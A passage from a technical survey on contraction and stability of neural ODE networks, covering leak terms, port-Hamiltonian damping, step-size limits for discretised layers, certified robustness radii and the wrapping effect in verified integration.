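The Jacobian is D(A − γI), where D again holds the activation slopes. If all the slopes are positive, the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts. But each slope scales a neuron's damping as well as its coupling to other neurons, so a saturated neuron, whose slope is near zero, has almost no damping.

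If A is the unit rotation (0, −1; 1, 0) and the activation slopes are 1 and 0, the symmetric part of the Jacobian is (−γ, −½; −½, 0). Its determinant is −¼ for every γ, so one eigenvalue is always positive. This eigenvalue is 0.21 for γ = 1 and 0.025 for γ = 10. A stronger leak lowers the logarithmic norm but never makes it negative. The slope of tanh only approaches 0, but the logarithmic norm is still positive once the second slope is small enough.

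Changing the norm does not produce contraction for any choice of γ. Since tanh never exceeds 1 in magnitude, no state moves faster than √n, so the distance between two states cannot fall by more than 2√n per unit of time. Contraction would require every distance, however large, to halve within the same fixed time.

Inside a bounded region the slopes stay above some positive number, and there the leak can work. In their 2025 paper, Zakwan and colleagues prove a condition for networks x′ = σ(Wx + b) whose slopes lie between d₁ > 0 and d₂. The diagonal of W must be negative, and every neuron i must satisfy

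2d₁|Wᵢᵢ| > ρ + d₂ Σ (|Wᵢⱼ| + |Wⱼᵢ|), summing over all j other than i

The proof uses Gershgorin's theorem, which implies that a symmetric matrix is positive definite if each diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A designer can satisfy the condition by subtracting enough from the diagonal of W, or encourage it by adding a penalty during training.

The condition is convenient but strict. For the unit rotation with slopes between 0.1 and 1, it demands γ > 10, even for a rate ρ close to zero. The exact requirement for a negative logarithmic norm is

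γ > (d₂ − d₁) / (2√(d₁d₂))

which is 1.42 for these slopes. A leaky ReLU with slopes 0.1 and 1 would therefore contract everywhere with γ = 1.5. For tanh with inputs of up to 5 in magnitude, where the slope falls to 0.00018, the requirement rises to 37.

A weak leak inside the activation also damps perturbations by less than its nominal strength. In the earlier switching example, a leak of γ = 0.1 lowers the growth rate of perturbations only from 0.232 to 0.177, because the leak is multiplied by the activation's average slope of 0.55.

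### A leak outside the activation

Saturation cannot switch off a leak that acts on the state directly:

x′ = −γx + σ(Ax + b)

The Jacobian is now DA − γI, and its logarithmic norm is μ(DA) − γ. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1, write D = ½I + E, where no entry of E exceeds ½ in magnitude. Then DA = ½A + EA. The first term is antisymmetric and contributes nothing to the logarithmic norm, while the second contributes at most ‖A‖/2. The flow therefore contracts in the Euclidean norm whenever

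γ > ‖A‖ / 2

at a rate of at least γ − ‖A‖/2, for every state and any time-varying bias. For the unit rotation, γ has to exceed 0.5. An unrestricted weight matrix W of the same norm could need twice as much, because only the bound μ(DW) ≤ ‖W‖ would then be available.

A weaker leak may not shrink perturbations, even if it gives every eigenvalue of the Jacobian a negative real part. With γ = 0.1 in the switching example, all the eigenvalues have real part −0.1 at every instant. But the term −γI only multiplies every perturbation by exp(−γt), which lowers the growth rate from 0.232 to about 0.13. Each cycle of 9.93 time units still multiplies the worst perturbation by 3.7.

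Other slopes can make perturbations grow faster than those in the example. A perturbation that starts at (0, 1) becomes (−3.05, 0) if the slopes are (1, 0) for 2.88 time units and then (1, 1) for 0.33. Exchanging the roles of the two neurons repeats the growth. The growth rate is 0.347, the highest that any schedule of slopes between 0 and 1 can produce. A leak between 0.347 and 0.5 therefore makes all perturbations die out eventually but may let them grow at first, which corresponds to contraction with a constant C above 1.

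Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, combined both positions of the leak. Their recurrent network follows

x′ = Ax + tanh(Wx + Vu + b)

where u is the input sequence. They build A and W, each from its own trainable matrix M, by the formula

(1 − β)(M + Mᵀ) + β(M − Mᵀ) − γI

With β = 1, this is an antisymmetric matrix plus a leak. A smaller β mixes in a symmetric part, which lets the network represent growth and decay as well as oscillation. The real parts of the eigenvalues lie between 2(1 − β) times the smallest and 2(1 − β) times the largest eigenvalue of M's symmetric part, minus γ. (The published interval lacks the factor 2.)

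Erichson and colleagues prove that an equilibrium attracts all states exponentially if W is invertible and the symmetric part of A is negative definite with its smallest singular value greater than ‖W‖. Although they do not state it, the same condition makes any two trajectories approach each other, whether or not an equilibrium exists. This is because μ(A + DW) is at most μ(A) + ‖W‖, which is negative under their condition.

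For β = 1 the condition requires an outer leak greater than ‖W‖, twice what an antisymmetric W needs. The inner leak also makes the condition harder to meet, because adding −γI to an antisymmetric matrix increases its norm, even though the inner leak can only lower the logarithmic norm. A second condition in the same theorem requires W + Wᵀ to be negative definite, which an antisymmetric W never satisfies.

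This parametrisation does not guarantee that the weights stay in the stable region during training. Erichson and colleagues acknowledge this and prove the weaker result that one training step changes the symmetric parts of A and W by an amount proportional to (1 − β)² as β approaches 1. A network that starts in the stable region therefore tends to stay there longer, but certifying stability requires checking the final weights.

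### Losing energy is not enough

Physics offers another way to add damping. Subtract from the antisymmetric matrix Ω a symmetric matrix R without negative eigenvalues:

x′ = (Ω − R)∇H(x)

Control engineers call such equations port-Hamiltonian when they also have inputs and outputs, the "ports". Without an input and with constant weights, the energy obeys

H′ = −∇HᵀR∇H ≤ 0

so it never increases. It is tempting to conclude that perturbations shrink too, but a perturbation is a difference between two states, and both can lose energy while moving apart.

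The Duffing oscillator, a particle in a double well with friction, shows this. Heilig, Püttschneider and colleagues (2026), in *Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks for Systems with Multiple Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, use it with the energy

H(q, p) = ½p² + ¼(q² − 1)²

and a friction of 0.1 on the momentum p. The wells lie at q = −1 and q = 1, with a barrier of height 0.25 between them at q = 0. Release two particles at rest from q = −0.001 and q = 0.001. Both start with slightly less energy than they would need to cross the barrier, and since they only lose energy, neither ever crosses. They settle at −1 and 1, a thousand times farther apart than they started. Starting closer to the barrier makes the factor as large as one likes, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all times.

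With constant weights, a contracting system can have only one equilibrium, because two equilibria would stay apart forever. Heilig and colleagues designed their network to have several, so that it can model objects such as a buckled beam, which can rest in two shapes. An earlier port-Hamiltonian network with a single energy minimum could learn only one of the oscillator's two wells, and its velocity prediction error on test data was 0.088. Their network, whose energy is a product with one factor for each well, reduced the error to 0.0009.

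*Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026) also uses a non-convex energy and the energy balance of a port-Hamiltonian neural ODE. The energy grows without bound far from the origin, so the states below any given energy form a bounded set. The energy balance can confine trajectories to such a set, but this does not guarantee contraction.

### The contractive Hamiltonian network

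To get contraction from this form, the energy must have a single bowl whose curvature stays within known limits. In their 2022 paper, Zakwan and colleagues set R = γI and add a quadratic term to the energy of the general Hamiltonian network:

H(x) = Σ G((Kx + b)ᵢ) + ½xᵀ(LᵀL + κI)x

x′ = (Ω − γI)(Kᵀσ(Kx + b) + (LᵀL + κI)x)

Here κ is a fixed positive number and L is a further trainable matrix. The curvature of the energy is the matrix B = KᵀDK + LᵀL + κI. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1, all eigenvalues of B lie between

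c₁ = κ + the smallest eigenvalue of LᵀL

c₂ = κ + the largest eigenvalue of LᵀL + ‖K‖²

When the weights vary with depth, c₁ is the smallest and c₂ the largest of these values over all times. Without the quadratic term, c₁ would be zero, because the energy is flat where neurons saturate.

The Jacobian is (Ω − γI)B. To see how much damping it needs, let β be the average of c₁ and c₂, and let α = (c₂ − c₁)/(c₂ + c₁), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how uneven the curvature is. Then B = β(I + E), where the norm of E is at most α. The even part gives βΩ − βγI, whose logarithmic norm is −βγ. The uneven part adds at most βα times the norm of Ω − γI, which is √(γ² + ‖Ω‖²). Together,

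μ(J) ≤ β(−γ + α√(γ² + ‖Ω‖²))

The right-hand side is negative exactly when γ²(1 − α²) > α²‖Ω‖². Inserting the definition of α turns this into

γ > ‖Ω‖ (c₂ − c₁) / (2√(c₁c₂))

Zakwan and colleagues reach the same limit through a matrix inequality from earlier work on port-Hamiltonian systems. With F = Ω − γI, they look for a positive definite matrix P such that the block matrix

(PF + FᵀP + (α² + ε)I, PF; FᵀP, −I)

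has no positive eigenvalue. The off-diagonal blocks account for the unknown variation of the curvature, and ε > 0 is a safety margin. They choose P = νI, a multiple of the identity, which reduces the problem to one scalar inequality:

ν²(γ² + ‖Ω‖²) − 2νγ + α² + ε ≤ 0

The left-hand side is smallest at ν = γ/(γ² + ‖Ω‖²). Substituting this value gives their published condition,

γ ≥ ‖Ω‖ √((α² + ε) / (1 − α² − ε))

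and letting ε go to zero recovers the threshold above. Its dependence on ‖Ω‖ is typical. *Power System Electromagnetic Transient Stability* (2025) lists only two groups of papers on contraction in port-Hamiltonian systems and notes an earlier requirement that the antisymmetric matrix be bounded relative to the damping.

Two dimensions are enough to show that no smaller γ will do in the Euclidean norm. If Ω is (0, 1; −1, 0) and B has the diagonal entries c₁ and c₂, the symmetric part of the Jacobian is

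(−γc₁, (c₂ − c₁)/2; (c₂ − c₁)/2, −γc₂)

The symmetric part of the Jacobian is negative definite exactly when γ²c₁c₂ exceeds (c₂ − c₁)²/4, the same threshold as before. For c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3, γ must exceed about 0.58. The logarithmic norm is 0.118 at γ = 0.5 and −0.034 at γ = 0.6.

The formula has the same form as the one for a leak inside the activation, with curvatures in place of slopes, and it fails for the same reason. Where the energy has little curvature, the damping term −γ∇H changes little from one state to the next, so a small c₁ requires a large γ. The digit-recognition networks of Zakwan and colleagues have L = 0 and κ = 0.0004. If ‖K‖ = 1, then c₁ = 0.0004 and c₂ = 1.0004, and the threshold for γ is about 25.

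An ordinary leak avoids this problem. For x′ = Ω∇H(x) − γx, the splitting of B used above shows that γ > ‖Ω‖(c₂ − c₁)/2 is enough for contraction. This threshold is 0.5 for the same curvatures. The leak can sometimes raise the energy, because it pulls the state towards the origin rather than the minimum of H. Losing energy is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for contraction.

The first theorem of Zakwan and colleagues names ε as the contraction rate, which cannot be right in general. Multiplying the whole energy by 0.01 slows the flow a hundredfold but leaves α and ε unchanged. Their second theorem has the correct scaling:

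‖Φ(T, T − t)‖ ≤ exp(−ρt/2), with ρ = εβ(γ² + ‖Ω‖²)/γ

For c₁ = 1, c₂ = 3 and γ = ‖Ω‖ = 1, the largest allowed ε is 0.25, and the bound gives a rate of 0.5. The exact rate in the two-dimensional example is 0.586, the same value that the bound on μ(J) gives.

c₂ depends on K and L, so every training step changes the threshold. Zakwan and colleagues therefore retune γ instead of training it. They run the network with the current γ, update the weights by backpropagation, compute the new c₁ and c₂, and reset γ and ε before the next step. They have no proof that this converges, but report that it never failed in their experiments. The differential equation is contracting after each reset, so training can stop after any of them.

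### Damping only the momentum

A mechanical system loses energy through friction, which acts on the momentum and leaves the position alone:

q′ = p

p′ = −∇U(q) − γp

With U(q) = Σ G((Kq + b)ᵢ), this is the second-order network with friction. We cannot use the Euclidean norm to show that it contracts, because the corresponding logarithmic norm is never negative. When two states have the same momentum and slightly different positions, the gap between their positions is momentarily constant and the difference in their momentum is only starting to grow from zero, so the rate of change of the distance between the states is zero.

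The remedy is a norm that also counts the product of the two differences. For one position variable and U(q) = ½q², let γ = 1 and measure a perturbation (u, v) of position and momentum by

V = u² + uv + v²

The perturbation obeys u′ = v and v′ = −u − v, which gives

V′ = 2uv + v² + u(−u − v) + 2v(−u − v) = −u² − uv − v² = −V

In this norm, every perturbation shrinks at a rate of exactly ½. The curves of constant V are ellipses tilted by 45°, with the long axis √3 times the short one. So in the Euclidean norm, the flow satisfies the looser definition of contraction with C = √3 ≈ 1.73 and ρ = ½.

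When the stiffness, the curvature of U, is constant, some tilted norm works for every positive γ. When it varies, one norm has to suit all the values it can take. Monmarché (2020), in *Almost sure contraction for diffusions on R^d. Application to generalised Langevin diffusions*, determined when this is possible. The setting there is Langevin dynamics, the same equation with random kicks, but two copies that receive the same kicks differ in a way that does not depend on them. If all eigenvalues of the curvature of U lie between λ > 0 and Λ, a fixed tilted norm shrinks whenever

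γ > √Λ − √λ

The condition is sharp in that, if U has curvature λ in every direction at one point and Λ in every direction at another, and γ is not above the required value, there is no fixed quadratic norm in which perturbations shrink everywhere. Monmarché also proves that no such norm exists if the curvature has no positive lower bound. The second-order network therefore needs an added quadratic energy as well as damping.

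Here too, perturbations can grow even when all frozen eigenvalues have negative real parts. For stiffness between 0.1 and 1, the damping threshold is 0.68. With γ = 0.3, all frozen eigenvalues have real part −0.15, yet perturbations grow at a rate of about 0.025 if the stiffness switches between 0.1 and 1 at the right moments. Perturbations can also die out when the condition fails. The swing discussed earlier, whose stiffness oscillates by 10% around 0.8, meets the condition only when γ exceeds 0.09, but γ of about 0.045 is enough to stop its resonance.

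The table compares the smallest γ for three kinds of damping, all applied to the energy ½‖p‖² + U(q) with the curvature of U in the given range. The first two threshold columns use the Euclidean norm, and the last uses a tilted norm.

| Curvature of U | Leak, −γx | Damping of all variables, −γ∇H | Damping of momentum only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 0.45 | 1.42 | 0.68 |
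| 0.01 to 1 | 0.50 | 4.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.0004 to 1.0004 | 0.50 | 25 | 0.98 |

Contraction can be slow even when the threshold is low. For γ ≥ 2√Λ, Monmarché gives an explicit norm (u² + 2uv/γ + v²/Λ for one position variable) and a guaranteed rate of λ/(3γ). In the last row, the guaranteed rate for γ just above 2 is only 0.00007. The true rate for a constant stiffness of 0.0004 is about 0.0002, which is still negligible for any realistic depth.

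More friction can slow contraction. For a constant stiffness of 1, perturbations decay at a rate close to 1 when γ is near 2, but at only 0.02 when γ = 50. Strong friction removes differences in momentum almost at once, so the positions then converge slowly.

### From a contracting flow to contracting layers

These thresholds do not automatically carry over to the layers. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that forward Euler can lose the guarantee even for x′ = −x. One layer with step size h multiplies the state by 1 − h, so distances grow if h exceeds 2.

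For a general flow, let δ be the difference between two states and Δ the difference between their velocities. One forward Euler layer changes the squared distance to

‖δ + hΔ‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2h δᵀΔ + h²‖Δ‖²

If the flow contracts at rate ρ and the velocity field has Lipschitz constant ℓ, the right-hand side is at most (1 − 2hρ + h²ℓ²)‖δ‖². The layer contracts if

h < 2ρ/ℓ²

and the bound is best at h = ρ/ℓ². Cisneros-Velarde and Bullo (2021), in *A Contraction Theory Approach to Optimization Algorithms from Acceleration Flows*, prove this limit for any fixed quadratic norm, tilted ones included. They state it for the distance to an equilibrium, but the calculation is the same for two arbitrary trajectories. Implicit Euler, which evaluates the velocity at the end of the step, shrinks distances by a factor of at least 1 + hρ for every positive h. Its drawback is that each layer has to solve an equation.

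The outer leak passes this test easily. For the unit rotation with γ = 1, the rate is 0.5 and ℓ is 1.62, so any h below 0.38 is safe. With h = 0.1, each layer multiplies distances by at most 0.962, compared with 0.951 for the exact flow over the same time.

The contractive Hamiltonian network has much more trouble. Zakwan and colleagues used forward Euler with h = 0.1 in their digit-recognition experiments. If γ = 25 and the curvature in some direction is close to 1, the damping alone multiplies a perturbation in that direction by

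1 − 0.1 × 25 = −1.5

The layer overshoots, so the perturbation comes out reversed and 1.5 times as large. Twelve such layers would magnify it more than a hundredfold if the neurons stayed unsaturated. The theorem still holds for the flow, but it does not cover these layers. Zakwan and colleagues left discretisation schemes that preserve contraction for future work. In a separate test on two-dimensional data, they used a step 160 times smaller, and the norms they measured never exceeded 1.

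Raising γ to 50 gives the flow a rate of 0.015 for the same curvatures, but it also makes the velocity field steeper, with ℓ about 50. *Wasserstein Stability of Contracting Flows* (2026) treats the ratio ℓ/ρ as a condition number and notes that flows with a large ratio need smaller steps. The ratio is about 3,300 here, compared with 3.2 for the outer leak above. The general step-size limit, 2ρ/ℓ², is 0.000012, which would require about 80,000 layers per unit of time. A direct calculation for the two-dimensional case allows steps up to 0.03. The general limit is so much stricter because it assumes that the slowest contraction and the steepest velocity occur in the same direction.

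Treating the parts of the equation separately can avoid much of this. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) splits a layer and applies the implicit midpoint rule to the antisymmetric linear part, so that this step preserves lengths. The damping step then only has to be non-expansive on its own.

For friction on the momentum, Leimkuhler, Paulin and Whalley (2023), in *Contraction and Convergence Rates for Discretized Kinetic Langevin Dynamics*, worked out how much such a splitting gains. They prove that forward Euler contracts in a tilted norm if γ ≥ 2√Λ and h < 1/(2γ), so stronger friction requires more layers. Their alternative consists of three exact substeps:

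1. Change the momentum by −h∇U(q).
2. Change the position by hp.
3. Multiply the momentum by exp(−γh).

When γ ≥ 5√Λ, the splitting scheme contracts for any step size h below 1/(8√Λ), however strong the friction. With Λ = 1 and γ = 50, the limit on h is 0.125 for the splitting and 0.01 for forward Euler. At h = 0.1, forward Euler's friction term alone would multiply a difference in momentum by −4, whereas the splitting's third substep multiplies it by 0.007.

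The order of the substeps matters. If friction acts after the change of momentum but before the change of position, it damps the new momentum before that momentum can change the position. Leimkuhler and colleagues find that the guaranteed rate of such a scheme falls to zero as the friction grows, and their proof again requires a step size of order 1/γ. The tilted norm also has to change with h, because with the norm from the continuous equation the admissible step would depend on λ as well.

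### Guarantees built into the layers

A designer can also skip the differential equation and build the guarantee directly into the layers. *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (Luong and Moon, 2026) does this for models of robots, because discretising a passive system, one that never gives out more energy than it has received, may destroy its passivity.

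Their network receives an input uₖ at every time step, updates a state xₖ and produces an output yₖ. The guarantee is incremental, meaning that it compares two trajectories. Writing Δ for the difference between them, Luong and Moon define

V(Δx) = ΔxᵀPΔx

with a positive definite matrix P that the network learns. In the passive case, each step satisfies

V(Δxₖ₊₁) − V(Δxₖ) ≤ ΔyₖᵀΔuₖ

If both trajectories receive the same inputs, the right-hand side is zero, so V cannot grow and the distance between the states, measured in a tilted quadratic norm, never increases. Ordinary dissipativity would not guarantee this, as the Duffing oscillator showed, because it concerns the energy of one trajectory at a time. The matrix inequality behind the guarantee is strict, so the distance shrinks, but the method does not prescribe a rate.

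That inequality involves P, all the weights and the range of the activation slopes. Luong and Moon train some of the matrices without constraints and compute P and the remaining weights from them with explicit formulas, so the inequality holds throughout training. This avoids solving it numerically at every training step, which would be slow. The computation per step grows with the cube of the total number of neurons.

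The tests used a mass on a spring with friction and robot arms with two and three joints. With 200 clean training samples, the constraint reduced accuracy in all three cases. The constrained network's mean prediction error was 0.058 on the three-joint arm, compared with 0.024 for an ordinary network, and 0.031 on the spring, compared with 0.025. With only 100 samples, the constrained network was more accurate than the ordinary one. A dissipative neural ODE that needs a numerical solver had an error of 0.108 on the spring and took 6.3 hours to train, while the layered network took about eight minutes.

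Luong and Moon also checked the inequality numerically, but they compared each trajectory with itself one time step earlier, not with one from another starting state. The guarantee for arbitrary pairs of trajectories comes only from the matrix inequality. Using it for a certified radius would also require the ratio of P's largest to smallest eigenvalue, because the square root of that ratio is the constant C in the Euclidean norm.

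## Certified radii with and without damping

A network with two state variables is enough to compare the radii that damped and undamped flows certify. Its encoder has Lipschitz constant 1. The encoded input x(0) then follows the equation

x′ = −γx + tanh(Ax), with A = (0, −1; 1, 0)

until T = 10. A linear read-out without a bias turns x(10) into one score per class, and its matrix W has norm 1.

The logarithmic norm of this flow is ½|d₁ − d₂| − γ, where d₁ and d₂ are the activation slopes, so it is at most 0.5 − γ. The encoder and the read-out both have Lipschitz constant 1, so the Lipschitz constant L of the whole classifier is at most exp((0.5 − γ)T). For an input whose top score leads by M = 1, the certified radius M/(√2 L) is as follows.

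| γ | Bound on the logarithmic norm | Bound on L at T = 10 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 148 | 0.0048 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.135 | 5.2 |

At T = 20, the three radii are 0.00003, 0.71 and 39.

The bound of 148 is pessimistic for this network. On the orbit that crosses the axes at a distance of 1.73 from the origin, a lap takes ten time units and stretches the worst perturbation only 5.1-fold, a figure calculated from how the lap time depends on the energy. But the bound also holds for every time-varying bias. Switching the slopes in the pattern that gives the growth rate of 0.347 makes a perturbation grow 28-fold within 9.6 time units, so no bound that holds for all biases can be much below 28.

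Galimberti and colleagues prove a far looser general bound for undamped networks, √n exp(QT). With n = 2 and Q = √2, the bound is about two million and the certified radius is 0.00000036. Zakwan and colleagues prove the bound exp(−ρT/2) for the contractive Hamiltonian network. If Ω is the unit rotation, ‖K‖ = 1, the quadratic term has κ = 1 and L = 0, and γ = 1, then ρ is at most 1.17. The bound at T = 10 is 0.0029, and a margin of 1 gives a certified radius of 241.

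Zakwan and colleagues call the network robust because they infer from a bound below 1 that a small change in the input cannot change the output significantly. But whether a change in the scores is significant depends on the margin, and a flow that shrinks perturbations usually shrinks the margin too.

### The margin shrinks too

The origin is an equilibrium of the example network, and every class ties there because all scores are zero. A valid radius therefore cannot exceed the distance from x(0) to the origin. With γ = 0.7, an input can have a margin of 1 only if its encoded state starts at least 5.2 from the origin. The radius of 5.2 is correct, but perhaps few inputs have a margin of 1.

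Replacing tanh by the identity makes the effect exact. The flow is then a uniformly damped rotation:

x(T) = exp(−γT) R x(0)

where R is a rotation matrix. If M₀ is the margin without damping, damping reduces it to exp(−γT)M₀. It also reduces the Lipschitz constant from ‖W‖ to exp(−γT)‖W‖. The certified radius is

exp(−γT)M₀ / (√2 exp(−γT)‖W‖) = M₀ / (√2‖W‖)

which does not depend on γ.

The same cancellation occurs in the nonlinear network when L is set to the bound exp((0.5 − γ)T). A state that starts at a small distance r from the origin ends about r exp(−γT) away from it, since tanh is nearly linear there. The margin is at most √2 times this final distance because ‖W‖ = 1. The certified radius is therefore at most about r exp(−0.5T), or 0.0067r at T = 10, for every γ.

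Damping still has one advantage, which appears when the bound takes account of where the states are. The value 0.5 allows for one saturated and one unsaturated neuron. In this network, however, the slopes differ by at most tanh² of the larger state component. Damping makes the states small, so their slopes are nearly equal and perturbations hardly grow.

With γ = 0.7, states that start within 0.5 of the origin shrink at a rate of at least 0.59, and the integral of ½|d₁ − d₂| over all time is at most 0.105. The flow's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1.11 exp(−γT) at any depth. Without damping, conservation of energy keeps each component of these states below 0.506, but the slopes can keep differing forever. The bound on the Lipschitz constant is then 3.0 at T = 10 and about 52,000 at T = 100.

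Suppose an input starts 0.25 from the origin and the read-out's class boundary passes through the origin at right angles to x(T), which is as far from x(T) as a boundary through the origin can be. The damped network then has a certified radius of at least 0.22 at every depth, close to the maximum possible 0.25. The undamped network has a certified radius of 0.084 at T = 10 and 0.000005 at T = 100. Restricting the calculation to states inside the ball being certified raises these values to 0.13 and 0.01. The actual stretching in the undamped network grows only linearly with T, so most of the difference between the two networks' certified radii comes from how loose the simple bound is for the undamped network.

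The exact cancellation also assumes exact arithmetic. If a bias moves the equilibrium away from the origin, the computer has to store the tiny difference between inputs as part of a state of ordinary size. 32-bit numbers have only about seven significant digits. With γ = 0.7, the factor exp(−γT) falls to about 10⁻⁷ at T = 23, and after that rounding can erase the difference between two classes.

A comparison of networks should therefore measure perturbations at the input, where this scaling has no effect. Zakwan and colleagues did so for a problem in the plane with three training points per class. The largest perturbation radius they found at which every point kept its correct class was 0.7 for their damped network and 0.21 for an ordinary neural ODE. But the ordinary network was not conserving, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from damping.

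### Uneven contraction

When contraction is faster in some directions than in others, the margin can shrink much more than the Lipschitz constant. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks*, give an example with decay rates 1 and 5:

x₁′ = −x₁

x₂′ = −5x₂

The flow is contracting, with a Lipschitz constant of exp(−T). Suppose class 1 lies on the positive x₂ axis, and the read-out assigns a state to class 1 if x₂ is greater than x₁. By T = 2, the flow moves the point (0, 1) to (0, 0.000045) and the perturbed point (0.001, 1) to (0.000135, 0.000045). The read-out assigns the perturbed point to class 2 because the perturbation has shrunk only to 14% of its original size, while the feature that identifies the class has shrunk to 0.005%.

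The smallest perturbation that changes the class is 0.00034, compared with 0.71 if the same read-out acted directly on the input. The certified radius is 0.00024, which correctly indicates that the classifier is fragile.

Zhao and colleagues state that any linear classifier fails in this way after enough time. A boundary exactly along x₂ = 0 is an exception, because x₂ never changes sign. But for (0, 1) to tolerate a perturbation of 0.5 at T = 2, a boundary through the origin must have a slope below 0.0006. Even then, the Lipschitz certificate gives a radius of only 0.00034, because it combines the small margin along x₂ with the slow decay along x₁.

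An outer leak multiplies all perturbations by the same factor, exp(−γT), so it adds no unevenness of this kind. Damping through the energy gradient, −γ∇H, can add a great deal. For example, with curvatures of 0.0004 and 1.0004 and γ = 25 (the threshold calculated earlier for the digit-recognition settings), the two-variable system decays at rates of 0.01 and 25.

Zhao and colleagues study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network. They argue that a flow with a single attracting equilibrium draws the features of all classes to the same point, and they recommend energy-conserving Hamiltonian flows instead. Their example is a good argument against relying on contraction alone, but it doesn't show that conservation protects the margin. In a Hamiltonian flow of standard form, a direction that stretches by a factor of s is paired with one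 that shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between them is s². A stretch of 55 gives the ratio of about 3,000 found in the two-rate example at T = 2.

### Enclosing the states of a trained network

When the design of an undamped network gives no useful bound, one can still try to prove one from the trained weights. The diameter of an energy level set limits how far apart two states of equal energy can drift, but it can never certify a class in the example network. The energy is the same at x and −x, so every level set is symmetric about the origin, and its diameter is at least twice the distance from any of its points to a boundary through the origin. The diameter therefore never rules out the perturbed state crossing that boundary.

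Verified integration is a more precise method. It computes a set that provably contains every solution from a given set of starting points. If the whole computed set lies on one side of the class boundary at time T, the label is certified for all those starting points. The method needs no Lipschitz constant, and it can account for discretisation and rounding errors.

The simplest sets are boxes, with one interval for each variable. They work badly for rotations, as Ramon Moore observed in 1965. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, retell Moore's example of a small square of starting points that rotates around the origin. After a short step, the square is tilted and no longer fits its old box. The program encloses it in a larger upright box, which contains points that no solution reaches. The next step rotates these extra points too, so the program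 needs a still larger box, and this repeated growth is called the wrapping effect.

If each step turns the square by a small angle h, the width of its box grows by a factor of cos h + sin h. One full turn takes 2π/h steps, so the total growth is

(cos h + sin h)^(2π/h)

As h approaches zero, this approaches e^(2π), or about 535, although the rotation itself does not enlarge the square. Larger steps cause less growth. With 45° steps, the box grows by a factor of √2 per step and 16 per full turn, and with 90° steps it doesn't grow. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, gives the general formula for repeatedly applying a matrix 𝑀. After n steps, the enclosure is too large by a factor of ‖𝑀‖ⁿ/‖𝑀ⁿ‖, which can grow exponentially.

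Damping curbs the growth of distances more readily than the growth of the boxes. In the example network, the box widths can grow at a rate of 1 − γ because the coupling between the variables always adds to them. With γ = 0.7, distances shrink at a rate of at least 0.2, but the boxes may still grow 20-fold by T = 10. The boxes are guaranteed to shrink only if γ > 1.

Better representations of the set reduce the problem. Neher and colleagues compare three:

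- A parallelepiped, a box with slanted sides, can turn and shear with a linear flow. Only the small numerical errors then need wrapping. The method fails when the parallelepiped becomes very thin, because it has to invert the matrix that describes its edges.
- Rudolf Lohner's QR method uses a rotated box with right angles, aligned with the longest edge of the parallelepiped. It encloses somewhat more than necessary but needs no difficult matrix inversion.
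- A Taylor model describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for the remaining error. It can follow curved sets, such as the crescents into which a nonlinear flow bends a square.

Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, treat wrapping as an instability of the numerical method, so eigenvalues can replace geometric arguments. In the rotation, for example, the matrix that moves the points has eigenvalues of absolute value 1, while the matrix that updates the box widths has the eigenvalue cos h + sin h.

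An undamped nonlinear network is harder to enclose than a pure rotation because its orbits run at different speeds, so the flow shears a square into an ever thinner strip. In two dimensions, a stretch of s gives the matrix of the strip's edges a condition number of s², and the parallelepiped method fails when that number is large.

Taylor models handle moderate shearing well. In one nonlinear example, Neher and colleagues start with a square of width 0.1 and take two steps of length 0.1 with third-order polynomials. The error interval for the first variable is then only 0.00028 wide. But in the simplest version of the method, these intervals often grow exponentially over longer runs, so practical versions absorb them into the polynomial or change the coordinates between steps.

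The number of variables is another obstacle. A general third-order polynomial has 10 coefficients in two variables, 969 in 16 variables and about 168 million in 1,000 variables, and the enclosure needs one such polynomial for each component of the state. The calculation must also be repeated for every input. The method can certify a small undamped network after training, but image classifiers with large states need coarser sets or another kind of guarantee.

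### Confinement to an energy region

Simone Betteti, Morteza Lahijanian and Luca Laurenti build a different certificate into the network in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*. They model physical systems such as drones, where an outside input u(t) acts on the state throughout its motion:

x′ = (Ω − R)∇H(x) + Gu

R is again the damping matrix, and G determines how the input enters. The energy changes at the rate

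H′ = −∇HᵀR∇H + (Gᵀ∇H)ᵀu

Take a local minimum of H and the connected region around it in which the energy stays below a chosen level. A trajectory can leave only by crossing the region's boundary, where the energy would have to rise. At a boundary point, the input can raise the energy by at most ‖Gᵀ∇H‖ ‖u‖ per unit of time. The state therefore cannot leave as long as

‖u‖ ≤ ∇HᵀR∇H / ‖Gᵀ∇H‖

at every boundary point. The numerator is the dissipation, and the denominator measures the exposure to the input. The smallest value of this ratio on the boundary is the tolerated input. Points where the exposure is zero impose no limit.

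An undamped network has R = 0, so the numerator is zero. The tolerated input is zero if the input can act anywhere on the boundary, because even a weak force can add energy there.

Suppose a damped oscillator has H = ½q² + ½p², damping γ in both variables, and an input that pushes on the momentum p. At a point on the circle of radius r, the damping can offset any input of size up to γr²/|p|. The tolerance is the smallest value of this bound, γr, which occurs at |p| = r. With γ = 0.1 and r = 1, the state stays inside the circle for every input of size up to 0.1.

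If friction acts only on the momentum, the ratio is γ|p|, which approaches zero near the points where the circle crosses the q axis, so the certified tolerance is zero despite the friction. A tilted region could have a positive tolerance, for the same reason that a system can be contracting in a tilted norm but not in the Euclidean norm.

Finding the exact minimum over a complicated boundary can take a lot of computation, so Betteti and colleagues also prove a lower bound. It is the weakest damping on the boundary times the smallest slope of the energy there, divided by the strongest action of the input there. For the oscillator with damping in both variables, these three values are γ, r and 1, so the lower bound is γr, which equals the exact tolerance.

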